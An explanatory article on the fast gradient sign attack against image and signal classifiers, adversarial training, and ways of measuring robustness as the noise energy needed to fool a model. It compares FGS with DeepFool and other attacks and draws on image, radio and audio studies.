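# Adversarial training against the fast gradient sign attack: robustness measured as noise energy, and the effect on test error

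## What are the fast gradient sign attack and adversarial training?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. A program slightly alters the training inputs to make the model's answers worse, then trains the model on the altered inputs with their correct labels. The fast gradient sign attack (FGS, often called FGSM) produces such inputs with little computation. It raises or lowers every value in an input, such as each pixel of an image, by the same small amount.

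Both methods build on a discovery that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make its answer wrong. They found such a change for every network and every image they tried, and a person could hardly see it. They called the altered images adversarial examples. The search was slow because it ran a general-purpose optimiser on each image separately. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced this search with a formula that needs a single gradient.

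### Classifiers, losses and test error

A classifier maps an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, to one of several labels. For an image, the numbers are pixel values. A neural network computes a score for each label, then uses the softmax function to convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Its answer is the label with the highest probability. The scores depend on the network's parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts.

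The loss $J(\theta, x, y)$ measures how bad the model's output is on an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. Most image classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

The gradient of the loss with respect to a set of numbers gives the rate at which the loss changes as each number increases. Training repeatedly moves the parameters $\theta$ a small step against their gradient to reduce the average loss on the training data. An attack keeps $\theta$ fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input, written $\nabla_x J$, which has one entry per pixel. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so anyone who has the model can get the input gradient with one backward pass.

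A large network can memorise its training examples, so a low training loss is weak evidence that it will classify new inputs correctly. Researchers therefore set aside test data that the model never trains on. The clean test error is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model misclassifies.

Most of the experiments on FGS use one of three image sets:

- MNIST, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe in *The MNIST Database*, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each of 28 by 28 grey pixels (784 values).
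- CIFAR-10, according to Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test colour images of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 values) in ten classes such as frog and truck.
- ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs, and the competition subset that most researchers use has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

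### The formula

Whether a change is small depends on how we measure the added noise $\eta = (\eta_1, \dots, \eta_n)$. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values $|\eta_i|$. The noise energy is the sum of the squares $\eta_i^2$, and the L2 norm is its square root, the ordinary length of $\eta$. The maximum norm, or $L_\infty$, is the largest single $|\eta_i|$. If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit changes by 0.25, on a scale where 0 is blank and 1 is full ink, the noise has a maximum norm of 0.25, an L2 norm of 7 and an L1 norm of 196.

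FGS limits the maximum norm of the change to $\epsilon$, which means that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this by noting that cameras often store images with 8 bits per pixel, which discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier should therefore ignore a change that is smaller than this in every pixel. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, called the choice reasonable but arbitrary. Changing one corner pixel by $\epsilon$ gives the same maximum norm as changing every pixel by $\epsilon$, though no human viewer would rate the two changes as equal.

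Within that limit, the attack looks for the noise that raises the loss most. For small changes the loss is close to a straight-line function of the input:

$$J(\theta, x + \eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \eta_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y).$$

Each pixel contributes its own term to the sum, so the best choice for each pixel is easy to read off. Where $g_i$ is positive, the pixel should go up by the full $\epsilon$, and where $g_i$ is negative it should go down by the full $\epsilon$. That gives the formula

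$$\eta = \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),$$

and, as far as the approximation holds, the loss rises by $\epsilon$ times the L1 norm of the gradient. Only the signs of the gradient survive. A pixel that barely affects the loss moves exactly as far as one that affects it a great deal.

A classifier with two inputs shows the whole mechanism. Give it the weights $(3, -1)$ and no bias, so that its score is $3x_1 - x_2$, and let it answer "yes" when the score is above zero. The input $(1, 1)$ has a score of 2, and "yes" is correct. Raising the loss here means lowering the score, so the attack decreases the first input, whose weight is positive, and increases the second. The input moves to $(1 - \epsilon, 1 + \epsilon)$ and the score becomes

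$$3(1 - \epsilon) - (1 + \epsilon) = 2 - 4\epsilon.$$

At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the score is still 1.6. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ it reaches zero, and the decision flips. Noise with random signs is much less effective on average. For instance, moving both inputs up raises the score by $2\epsilon$, and the average effect over the four combinations of up and down is zero.

For a linear classifier like this one, no other noise within the limit increases the loss more than FGS noise does. For a deep network, FGS is an approximation that is good only to the extent that the loss is close to linear over a distance of $\epsilon$. In either case, the noise may not be enough to cause a wrong answer.

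### Why small changes add up

In the example the score moved by $4\epsilon$, which is $\epsilon$ times the average weight size (2) times the number of inputs (2). Goodfellow and colleagues built their explanation of adversarial examples on the general version of this. If a linear model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average size $m$, the attack shifts the output by

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n.$$

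The shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs $n$, even though the noise on each input stays at $\epsilon$. Random noise of the same size shifts the output far less because its contributions mostly cancel. When all the weights have the same magnitude, noise with random signs typically shifts the output by about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. The attack's shift is then 28 times as large as that of random noise on an MNIST digit, and about 55 times as large on a CIFAR-10 image.

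Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, are linear enough to be vulnerable to the attack. Designers favour components that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train. An example is the maxout unit, which outputs the largest of several linear functions of its input. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit steadily along the FGS direction, a maxout network's scores changed along nearly straight segments, and the network misclassified the digit over a wide range of $\epsilon$. This result is hard to reconcile with Szegedy and colleagues' view that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" scattered through the space of images.

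The linear account could also explain why one model's adversarial examples often fool another. If different models all resemble the same linear classifier, they should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a maxout network and tested them on a softmax classifier, a linear model with a softmax on top. Where both models erred, they assigned the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs near stored reference points, matched the maxout network's wrong label in 54.3% of the cases where both erred. So linear behaviour accounts for a good part, though not all, of the shared mistakes.

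Tanay and Griffin disputed the central step of the argument. They pointed out that the shift grows with $n$, but so does the clean score if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, so the ratio between the two stays constant. To test this, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. The change per pixel needed to fool the classifier on 99% of the test digits was about the same at both sizes, although the larger images had about fifty times as many pixels. They also built two artificial classes of images, one with a black right half and one with a white right half, on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples, because changing its answer requires turning the black half towards white, which also changes the class for a human viewer.

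The objection holds against the claim that many inputs are enough by themselves, but it is weaker against the claim that they often matter. Enlarging a digit adds near-copies of existing pixels, so the clean score grows as fast as the attack's effect on it. But if the weights are unrelated to the image, the positive and negative terms of the clean score largely cancel, so the score grows only with $\sqrt{n}$ and the attack's effect overtakes it.

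Later proofs concern this second situation. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a gradient step similar to FGS produces adversarial examples in fully connected networks with random weights. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a similar result for random convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. With high probability, one plain gradient step flips the decision at an L2 distance of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $\|x\|$ is the L2 norm of the input and $d$ is the number of input values. The noise needed therefore shrinks relative to the image as $d$ grows. Both proofs cover only random networks, so it remains unclear how much of the weakness of trained networks has this cause.

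Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, wrote that researchers have reached no consensus on what causes adversarial examples. They propose superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions to hold them separately. In small models, they could control robustness by controlling superposition. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) instead attributes adversarial examples to geometry, because the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class has a far higher dimension than the set of natural images that people would put there. The FGS formula does not depend on which explanation is correct, since it requires only that the loss be roughly linear over a short distance.

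### How often undefended models fail

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on several models that had no defence against it.

| Model | Images | Epsilon | Error under FGS | Average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

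A maxout network misclassified about 1% of clean digits but about 90% of attacked ones, and it gave its wrong answers with very high confidence. The RBF network also misclassified more than half of the attacked digits, but with almost no confidence, which is closer to how one would want a model to fail. Combining twelve maxout networks into an ensemble helped little, as the error was 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole ensemble.

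Goodfellow and colleagues defended the seemingly large epsilon of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank, and people read the altered digits without difficulty. The CIFAR-10 epsilon is not comparable because it uses a different scale, on which pixel values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

Much less noise is enough to make a network misclassify photographs. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, attacked Inception v3, a standard network of the time, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A change of 2 brightness levels out of 255 halved the share of images it classified correctly. Larger steps did almost no further damage until epsilon reached 32. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports the same pattern, with an error between 63% and 69% over that range. On a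 truly linear model, the damage would have kept growing. One long step along the initial gradient evidently does much less harm than noise of the same size could.

### Training on the attack, and attacking in many steps

Adversarial training generates new adversarial examples against the current model throughout training, and trains the model on them with their original labels. The loss often includes the clean inputs too. Unlike FGS, a multi-step attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, computes a new gradient at each one, and pulls the noise back whenever it exceeds epsilon.

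The extra steps make PGD a much stronger attack than FGS. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated FGS as a crude one-step attempt to find the worst noise within the limit, and PGD as a more powerful one. Even FGS reduced their undefended MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4% at an epsilon of 0.3. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50, a common image network, fell from 81.48% to 17.09% under FGS and to 2.00% under ten steps of PGD, both at an epsilon of 0.1.

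FGS needs only one gradient computation per image, compared with ten for ten steps of PGD. Szegedy and colleagues had already trained networks on adversarial examples in 2013, but their slow search made this impractical at scale. The one-step formula removed that obstacle. Even the single backward pass can now be a bottleneck. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a linear prediction of the gradient from the network's internal values, which raised the number of examples produced per second by 532% and kept much of the attack's strength.

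## How is robustness measured as the noise energy needed to fool a model?

The error rate under FGS depends on both the model and the epsilon the experimenter picked. A second measure of robustness doesn't require fixing the noise in advance. An attack searches for the smallest noise that changes the model's decision on each test input, and the experimenter reports the average size of that noise over the test set. A larger average means the model is more robust.

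### Definitions and conversions

Let $k(x)$ be the label that a classifier gives to the input $x$. The minimal perturbation is the smallest noise $r$ that changes this label. In the L2 norm its size is

$$\Delta(x) = \min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad k(x + r) \neq k(x).$$

The minimal noise energy $E$ is the square of the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, the surface where the model's two highest scores are equal.

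Papers report the size of the noise in several units. Szegedy and colleagues used the root-mean-square distortion, which is roughly the change to a typical pixel:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i r_i^2}{n}} = \frac{\|r\|_2}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, instead compared the noise with the image. Their measure is the relative noise norm $\rho$, the average over a test set of $\|r\|_2 / \|x\|_2$. Engineers who work with sound or radio express the same comparison as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB):

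$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\|x\|_2^2}{\|r\|_2^2} = -20 \log_{10} \frac{\|r\|_2}{\|x\|_2}.$$

A relative noise norm of 1 corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, 0.1 to 20 dB, and 0.01 to 40 dB. Every tenfold increase in noise energy lowers the ratio by 10 dB.

FGS noise is easy to convert because every pixel changes by the same amount. The table does this for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels at an epsilon of 0.25, assuming the digit itself has an L2 norm of 10.

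| Measure | For FGS noise | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root-mean-square distortion | $\epsilon$ | 0.25 |
| L2 norm | $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$ | 7 |
| Noise energy | $n\epsilon^2$ | 49 |
| Relative norm | $\epsilon\sqrt{n} / \lVert x \rVert_2$ | 0.7 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | $-20\log_{10}(\text{relative norm})$ | 3.1 dB |

These conversions are exact for a single image, but not for averages. If one image needs noise of norm 1 and another needs noise of norm 3, squaring the mean norm gives 4, but the mean energy is 5. An energy calculated from a published average norm is therefore a lower bound on the average energy.

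The choice of unit can also reverse a comparison. Szegedy and colleagues reported an average distortion of 0.0065 for AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, and 0.058 for a small MNIST network. AlexNet is nine times as fragile by that measure, but the MNIST network is more fragile by L2 norm. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the noise on it has an L2 norm of about 2.5, compared with 1.6 for an MNIST digit. Noise energies are comparable only between models that take the same inputs on the same scale.

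The measure also doesn't show how accurate a model is. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) pointed out in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that a classifier giving every input the same label is perfectly robust. Noise energy therefore needs to be reported with the clean test error.

### What FGS costs on a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, both the minimum and the cost of FGS have exact formulas. Let the score be $s = w^\top x + b$, and let its sign decide the label. The boundary is then flat, and the shortest path to it runs along the weight vector $w$. A step of length $t$ in that direction changes the score by $t\|w\|_2$, so the noise must have length $|s| / \|w\|_2$. FGS changes the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, so it needs $\epsilon = |s| / \|w\|_1$, and it spends $\epsilon^2$ on each of the $n$ inputs. The two energies are

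$$E_{\min} = \left(\frac{s}{\|w\|_2}\right)^2, \qquad E_{\text{FGS}} = n\left(\frac{s}{\|w\|_1}\right)^2.$$

The earlier classifier with weights $(3, -1)$ has a score of 2 at the input $(1, 1)$. The L2 norm of its weights is $\sqrt{10}$ and the L1 norm is 4. The lowest-energy noise that brings the score to 0 is $(-0.6, 0.2)$, which moves the input to $(0.4, 1.2)$ and has an energy of 0.4. FGS, with its epsilon of 0.5, uses an energy of 0.5 because it changes both coordinates by the same amount, though the second has only a third of the first's effect on the score.

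FGS uses $n\|w\|_2^2 / \|w\|_1^2$ times the minimum noise energy. This ratio is 1 when all weights have the same magnitude, and it approaches $n$ when one weight is much larger than the rest. For a large number of normally distributed weights it is $\pi/2$, so FGS uses about 57% more energy than necessary. If FGS needs twenty times the minimum on a deep network, the likely reasons are very unequal gradients, a curved boundary, or how the experimenter set epsilon.

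### Three ways to get a number out of FGS

No such formula exists for a deep network, so experimenters use the attack itself to measure robustness. They do this with FGS in three ways.

One way to measure this energy is to raise epsilon separately for each input until the model's classification changes. Ben Amor, Stier and Granitzer (2021), in *Correlation Analysis Between the Robustness of Sparse Neural Networks and Their Random…*, started each MNIST digit at an epsilon of 0.001 and added 0.01 at a time until the network misclassified it. They averaged epsilon over the digits that the network eventually misclassified. The noise energy for each digit is $784\epsilon^2$.

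Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single epsilon for the whole test set, the smallest at which the network misclassified 90% of the images. This avoids a separate search for each image, but it treats every image as though it needed the same amount of noise.

The last option is to plot the error, or the robust accuracy, against the amount of noise. If each image has one threshold at which the model's prediction flips, the curve also gives the results of the other two procedures. Accuracy falls to 50% at the median threshold and to 10% at the threshold of the 90% rule, and the area under the accuracy curve is the mean threshold.

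The median, the mean and the 90% rule can give very different results. Suppose the model's prediction flips at an epsilon of 0.1 for eight of ten MNIST digits and at 0.3 for the other two. The median is 0.1, the mean is 0.14, and the 90% rule gives 0.3. In energy, the 90% rule assigns 70.6 to every digit, although eight of them need only 7.8 and the average is 20.4.

All three procedures can mislead in other ways too:

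- **Inputs that FGS never fools.** Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that on some datasets FGS could not fool every image, however large they made epsilon. This is why they stopped at 90%. An average over successes, like the one that Ben Amor and colleagues used, drops exactly the inputs that resisted longest, so the model looks weaker against FGS than it is. Yet these inputs may be easy to fool with noise in another direction.
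- **Flips that reverse.** On a curved boundary, an image can become misclassified at one epsilon and correctly classified again at a larger one. A search that starts small and rises in fine steps finds the first flip. Bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval, may find a later one.
- **Zero gradients.** FGS leaves a pixel alone when its gradient is exactly zero, so the energy is $\epsilon^2$ times the number of pixels that move, which can be less than $n\epsilon^2$. If the whole gradient rounds to zero, as it can when a model is extremely confident, FGS adds no noise at any epsilon and the model appears impossible to fool.
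- **Clipping.** A pixel that is already black cannot get darker. If every pixel of a digit is exactly 0 or 1 and half of the changes point outside that range, clipping removes half of the noise energy. At an epsilon of 0.25 the energy falls from 49 to 24.5 and the norm from 7 to about 4.9. Someone who reports $n\epsilon^2$ after clipping overstates the noise. Szegedy and colleagues required valid pixel values in their search, whereas the DeepFool definition has no such condition, so the two do not measure quite the same distance.
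- **Inputs that the model already gets wrong.** Their distance is zero if the goal is a wrong answer, and positive if the goal is a changed answer. The distinction is large for a weak classifier. One ImageNet network in the DeepFool experiments, CaffeNet, had a test error of 42.6%. If those images count towards the 90%, the attack only has to fool another 47.4% of the test set.

The choice between mean and median matters because a few very robust inputs can pull the mean up. It matters even more when an attack fails on some inputs, because a failed search returns no distance. To compute a mean, the experimenter must then drop those inputs or invent values for them, whereas the median is still defined as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the inputs.

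### How close FGS comes to the minimum

DeepFool estimates the minimal perturbation by applying the linear formula repeatedly. At the current point, the algorithm computes the score of every label and the gradient of each score. For each rival label $k$ it takes the gap $f'_k$ between that label's score and the score of the original label, together with the gradient $w'_k$ of the gap. If the scores were linear, the boundary with that label would lie at a distance of

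$$\frac{|f'_k|}{\|w'_k\|_2}.$$

The algorithm picks the rival class with the nearest boundary and steps exactly the distance to that boundary. If the decision has not changed, it computes gradients at the new point and repeats. At the end it increases the total noise by 2% to make sure the image is across the boundary. For a linear classifier, the first step gives the exact answer. Fewer than three steps were typically enough on the networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried.

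They compared DeepFool with FGS on six networks, using the 90% rule to set epsilon for FGS. The first two numerical columns below are their relative noise norms. The others come from the conversions above, and the energy ratio is the square of the ratio between the two average norms.

| Network | Images | DeepFool | FGS | DeepFool, dB | FGS, dB | Energy ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
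| LeNet | MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 14 | 0 | 25 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 19 | 8 | 13 |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 33 | 18 | 27 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 30 | 18 | 19 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | 51 | 29 | 170 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | 54 | 27 | 610 |

On MNIST, the FGS noise for LeNet was as large as the digit. DeepFool changed GoogLeNet's decision with noise that had about 1/500 of the photograph's norm, while FGS used roughly 600 times as much energy. Szegedy and colleagues' slow search gave slightly higher estimates than DeepFool on the four smaller networks (0.25 against 0.20 for LeNet on MNIST), but it took more than 4 seconds per digit, compared with 110 milliseconds for DeepFool and 20 for FGS.

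These ratios exaggerate the inefficiency of the FGS direction, because every image received the epsilon that the hardest-to-fool images required. A per-image search along the same direction would have given a lower average. Part of the gap also comes from measuring FGS in a norm that it does not try to minimise. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the comparison in the maximum norm on the four smaller networks, with a version of DeepFool whose steps have the form

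$$\frac{|f'_k|}{\|w'_k\|_1} \operatorname{sign}(w'_k).$$

This is an FGS-style step, with epsilon recomputed from the linear formula for each image at each step. In this norm, FGS used between 1.9 and 3 times as much noise as DeepFool. On LeNet, it needed 0.26 of the largest pixel value, against 0.10 for DeepFool. So FGS remained well above the minimum in its own norm, but by much less than in L2. The choice of estimate can also change whether a given kind of training appears to help, as it did for one fine-tuned network in the same paper.

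DeepFool does not find the smallest noise that fools a model. That noise would end exactly on the decision boundary and meet it at a right angle. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, checked both conditions on CIFAR-10 networks. They could shrink DeepFool's noise by about a tenth before the share of fooled images dropped sharply. The angle was further off. The cosine between the noise and the perpendicular to the boundary should be 1, but it averaged 0.89 on the small LeNet and only 0.14 on a ResNet-18.

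Their correction adds one operation. Once DeepFool has reached a misclassified point, SuperDeepFool computes the perpendicular there, projects the noise onto it, and starts again from the shortened noise if the image has returned to its original class. The improvement in the median L2 norm was large:

| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool | Energy ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, trained for robustness | 5.31 | 1.37 | 15 |
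| CIFAR-10, standard training | 0.26 | 0.09 | 8 |
| ImageNet, standard training | 0.31 | 0.09 | 12 |

The extra computation was small, at 25 gradient computations per image instead of 14 on CIFAR-10. On the MNIST network, DeepFool also failed on 6.6% of the digits. C&W, an attack by Carlini and Wagner that minimises the L2 norm by general-purpose optimisation, fooled the network on only 4.63% after 90,000 gradient computations. Someone who tested the network only with C&W could have concluded that it was almost impossible to fool.

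The published DeepFool distances are therefore best read as upper bounds on the minimum noise needed to fool a model. If some noise fools the model, the minimum can be no larger, but failing to find smaller noise doesn't prove that none exists. So the true gap between FGS and the minimum is probably larger than the DeepFool comparison shows, after allowing for the shared epsilon.

SuperDeepFool also gives an idea of how much the choice of average matters. On a CIFAR-10 network that other researchers had trained adversarially, the mean norm was 0.81 and the median 0.73. The squared mean is therefore 23% larger than the squared median, which is a modest gap compared with the difference between attacks.

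### Adversarial noise and random noise

A noise energy is hard to interpret on its own, so it is usually compared with the energy of random noise needed to fool the same model. Random noise mostly cancels out in a linear model's score, so for an input with $d$ dimensions, it needs about $\sqrt{d}$ times the norm of the smallest perturbation that fools the model, or about $d$ times the energy.

Fawzi and colleagues proved a precise version of this. They defined robustness to random noise as the largest norm at which noise in a random direction has at most a small, fixed probability of changing the decision. For a probability of 1%, they proved that the ratio of the two norms is between about $0.31\sqrt{d}$ and $1.07\sqrt{d}$, which is between 9 and 30 for an MNIST digit.

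They then trained a linear support vector machine to tell 4s from 5s, after scaling every image to an L2 norm of 1. Fooling it took adversarial noise of norm 0.08 on average, or random noise of norm 0.97. The ratio of the norms is 12, well inside the predicted range, and the ratio of the energies is about 150. The average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of the other class was 0.72, so changing one real digit into another took a change nine times as large as the adversarial noise. The more flexible classifiers were more accurate and harder to fool. The best one had a test error of 0.5%, compared with 7.0% for the linear machine, and fooling it took adversarial noise of norm 0.32, which has 16 times the energy.

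Szegedy and colleagues had found the same gap in neural networks. For each of six MNIST models, they measured the average distortion needed to make the model misclassify every training digit. They also added Gaussian noise, an independent draw from a normal distribution for each pixel. With a standard deviation of 0.3, this noise has an energy of about 71.

| Model | Training error, clean | Adversarial distortion | Adversarial energy | Training error, Gaussian noise |
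| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, weak weight decay | 6.7% | 0.062 | 3.0 | 15.6% |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 10% | 0.10 | 7.8 | 11.3% |
| Linear, strong weight decay | 21.2% | 0.14 | 15.4 | 22.7% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 0.058 | 2.6 | 5% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 0.065 | 3.3 | 4.3% |
| Autoencoder with softmax | 0.57% | 0.086 | 5.8 | 3.1% |

The network with 100 units per layer misclassified every digit under an attack with an energy of 2.6, but only one digit in twenty under random noise with 27 times as much energy. On unseen test digits, a similar network had an error of 2% without noise, 2.2% under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.06, and 100% under adversarial noise of about the same energy. When Szegedy and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise to 1, people could hardly read the digits, but the accuracy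 was still 51%.

The three linear models also show why robustness should be reported alongside test error. The model with the strongest weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, took about five times as much noise energy to fool as the model with the weakest. However, its test error was 20%, compared with 7.4% for the model with the weakest weight decay.

The proof for linear models does not cover these networks, but *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended it to nonlinear classifiers whose boundary is nearly flat near the input. The result also covers partly random noise, where an attacker chooses the best noise within a random $m$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space. The norm needed to fool the model is then about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the minimum, so an attacker restricted to a random hundredth of the dimensions needs about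 ten times the norm.

They tested this prediction on two small networks and two large ImageNet networks, with subspaces ranging from all the dimensions down to a hundredth of them. The average norm was never more than 10% above the prediction, which suggests that the boundaries are close to flat at that scale. For an ImageNet photograph, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 400, so fully random noise needs roughly 150,000 times the energy of the minimal perturbation. A model can therefore pass a random-noise test easily even when a very small, well-chosen perturbation would make it give a wrong answer.

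### Radio signals and sound

For images, the energy of the noise is only a rough guide to what people notice. In radio, it has a direct physical meaning because an attacker has to transmit the noise. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018) considers an attacker who sends a low-power signal that adds to the legitimate one at the receiver, where a network tries to recognise the type of modulation (the way the signal encodes data).

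The energy of an FGS perturbation does not depend on the gradient's size. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (2019) uses this to calculate, in closed form, the epsilon that gives a chosen ratio of transmission energy to perturbation energy. In that paper's scenario, the transmitter itself adds the perturbation to confuse an eavesdropper. Its total power is fixed, so a stronger perturbation leaves less power for the message.

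Other radio papers use related ratios. *Conformal Shield* (2024) reports the perturbation-to-signal power ratio, which is the signal-to-noise ratio above turned upside down. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024), in *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, compared the perturbation with the background noise that the received signal already contains. If $S$ is the ratio of signal power to background noise power, the background accounts for a share $1/(S+1)$ of the received energy, and the perturbation-to-noise ratio is

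$$\text{PNR} = \frac{\|r\|_2^2\,(S + 1)}{\|x\|_2^2}.$$

Zhang and colleagues followed the convention that a perturbation is imperceptible when this ratio is below 1. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, where $S$ is 10, a perturbation at that limit has a relative norm of 0.30. Radio engineers would therefore call some perturbations imperceptible that would be plainly visible in most photographs. For each signal, Zhang and colleagues used line search or bisection to look for the smallest norm that caused an error. Their attack scaled the gradient itself, rather than its sign, to a fixed L2 norm. For a linear model, the gradient is the direction that needs the least energy to cause an error.

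The most extreme example of FGS overestimating the noise an attacker needs comes from audio. Prinz and Flexer (2020), in *End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification*, attacked a network that recognised 12 kinds of instrument and voice with 83.5% accuracy. For each attack, they searched for the settings that gave the highest average signal-to-noise ratio while still fooling the network on at least 150 of 200 recordings.

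| Noise | Recordings fooled | Signal-to-noise ratio | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGS | 153 | −7.7 dB | 25.0% |
| PGD | 152 | 40.1 dB | 17.1% |
| Adapted C&W | 153 | 44.2 dB | 20.1% |
| White noise | – | 42.2 dB | 79% |

A ratio of −7.7 dB means that the FGS noise had about six times the energy of the recording. PGD needed about 60,000 times less energy to fool the same number of recordings. FGS fooled at most 179 recordings at any setting, and the noise then had 300 times the energy of the sound, which left the recordings too distorted to be meaningful. White noise at about the level of the iterative attacks barely lowered the accuracy.

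The average of several decibel values corresponds to the geometric mean of the energy ratios, so a few recordings with very loud noise affect it less than they would affect the average noise energy.

### Measurement in 2025 and 2026

Recent work rarely relies on FGS to estimate the minimum noise needed to fool a model. *TabAttackBench* (2025) compares attacks on tabular data, including FGS, PGD and attacks that minimise the L2 norm. C&W found the closest adversarial examples, while PGD and FGS produced some of the most distant. On one particle-physics dataset, for instance, PGD's examples against a logistic regression lay at an L2 distance of 1.62, significantly further than those of the other attacks.

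Papers now commonly check an attack by reporting the median distance it needs to fool a model alongside the model's accuracy at one fixed noise level. In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026), an older attack needed a median L2 distance of 16.33 to fool an image classifier, and it left accuracy at 97% when the distance was limited to 2. The new attack needed only 1.30 to 1.49, depending on the variant, and cut accuracy to 26–32% at the same limit. The model had looked robust only because the older attack was poor at finding small perturbations.

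Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tried to reduce this dependence on any one attack. They ran seven iterative attacks that minimise the noise, including restarts from random points and runs aimed at particular wrong labels, and kept the smallest noise that fooled the model on each image. Every successful attack gives an upper bound on the true minimum, so adding another attack can't move the estimate further from it. They then plotted robust accuracy against the noise limit and used the area under the curve as a summary, counting images the model already misclassified as needing no noise.

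This takes far more computation than FGS. Scionis and colleagues chose subsets of the pool that used between 4,000 and 12,000 forward and backward passes per image. They selected the subsets using 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. On 12 of those 13, the largest subset came at least as close to the best known curve in the L2 norm as AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

Their curves also show that one model can be more robust than another at the usual noise limit and less robust at a larger one. When Scionis and colleagues raised the L2 limit above its standard value of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places in the ranking. The area under the curve gives a single ranking without a chosen limit, but that ranking still depends on the norm and on the attacks in the pool.

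## How does training on these examples change a model?

Two sets of weights can fit the clean examples equally well even though one withstands several times as much noise energy as the other. Adversarial training makes the loss depend on this difference, which does not affect the loss in ordinary training.

### One training step

Nøkland (2015), in *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, broke the method into five operations. A program repeats them for every mini-batch, a small group of training examples that it processes together:

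1. Run the clean inputs forward through the network.
2. Compute the loss and backpropagate its gradient past the first layer, to the inputs themselves.
3. Add $\epsilon$ times the sign of that gradient to the inputs.
4. Run the altered inputs forward, compute the loss with the original labels, and backpropagate again.
5. Update the weights with the gradients from the second backward pass.

The clean inputs serve only to compute the noise, so the objective is the adversarial loss alone:

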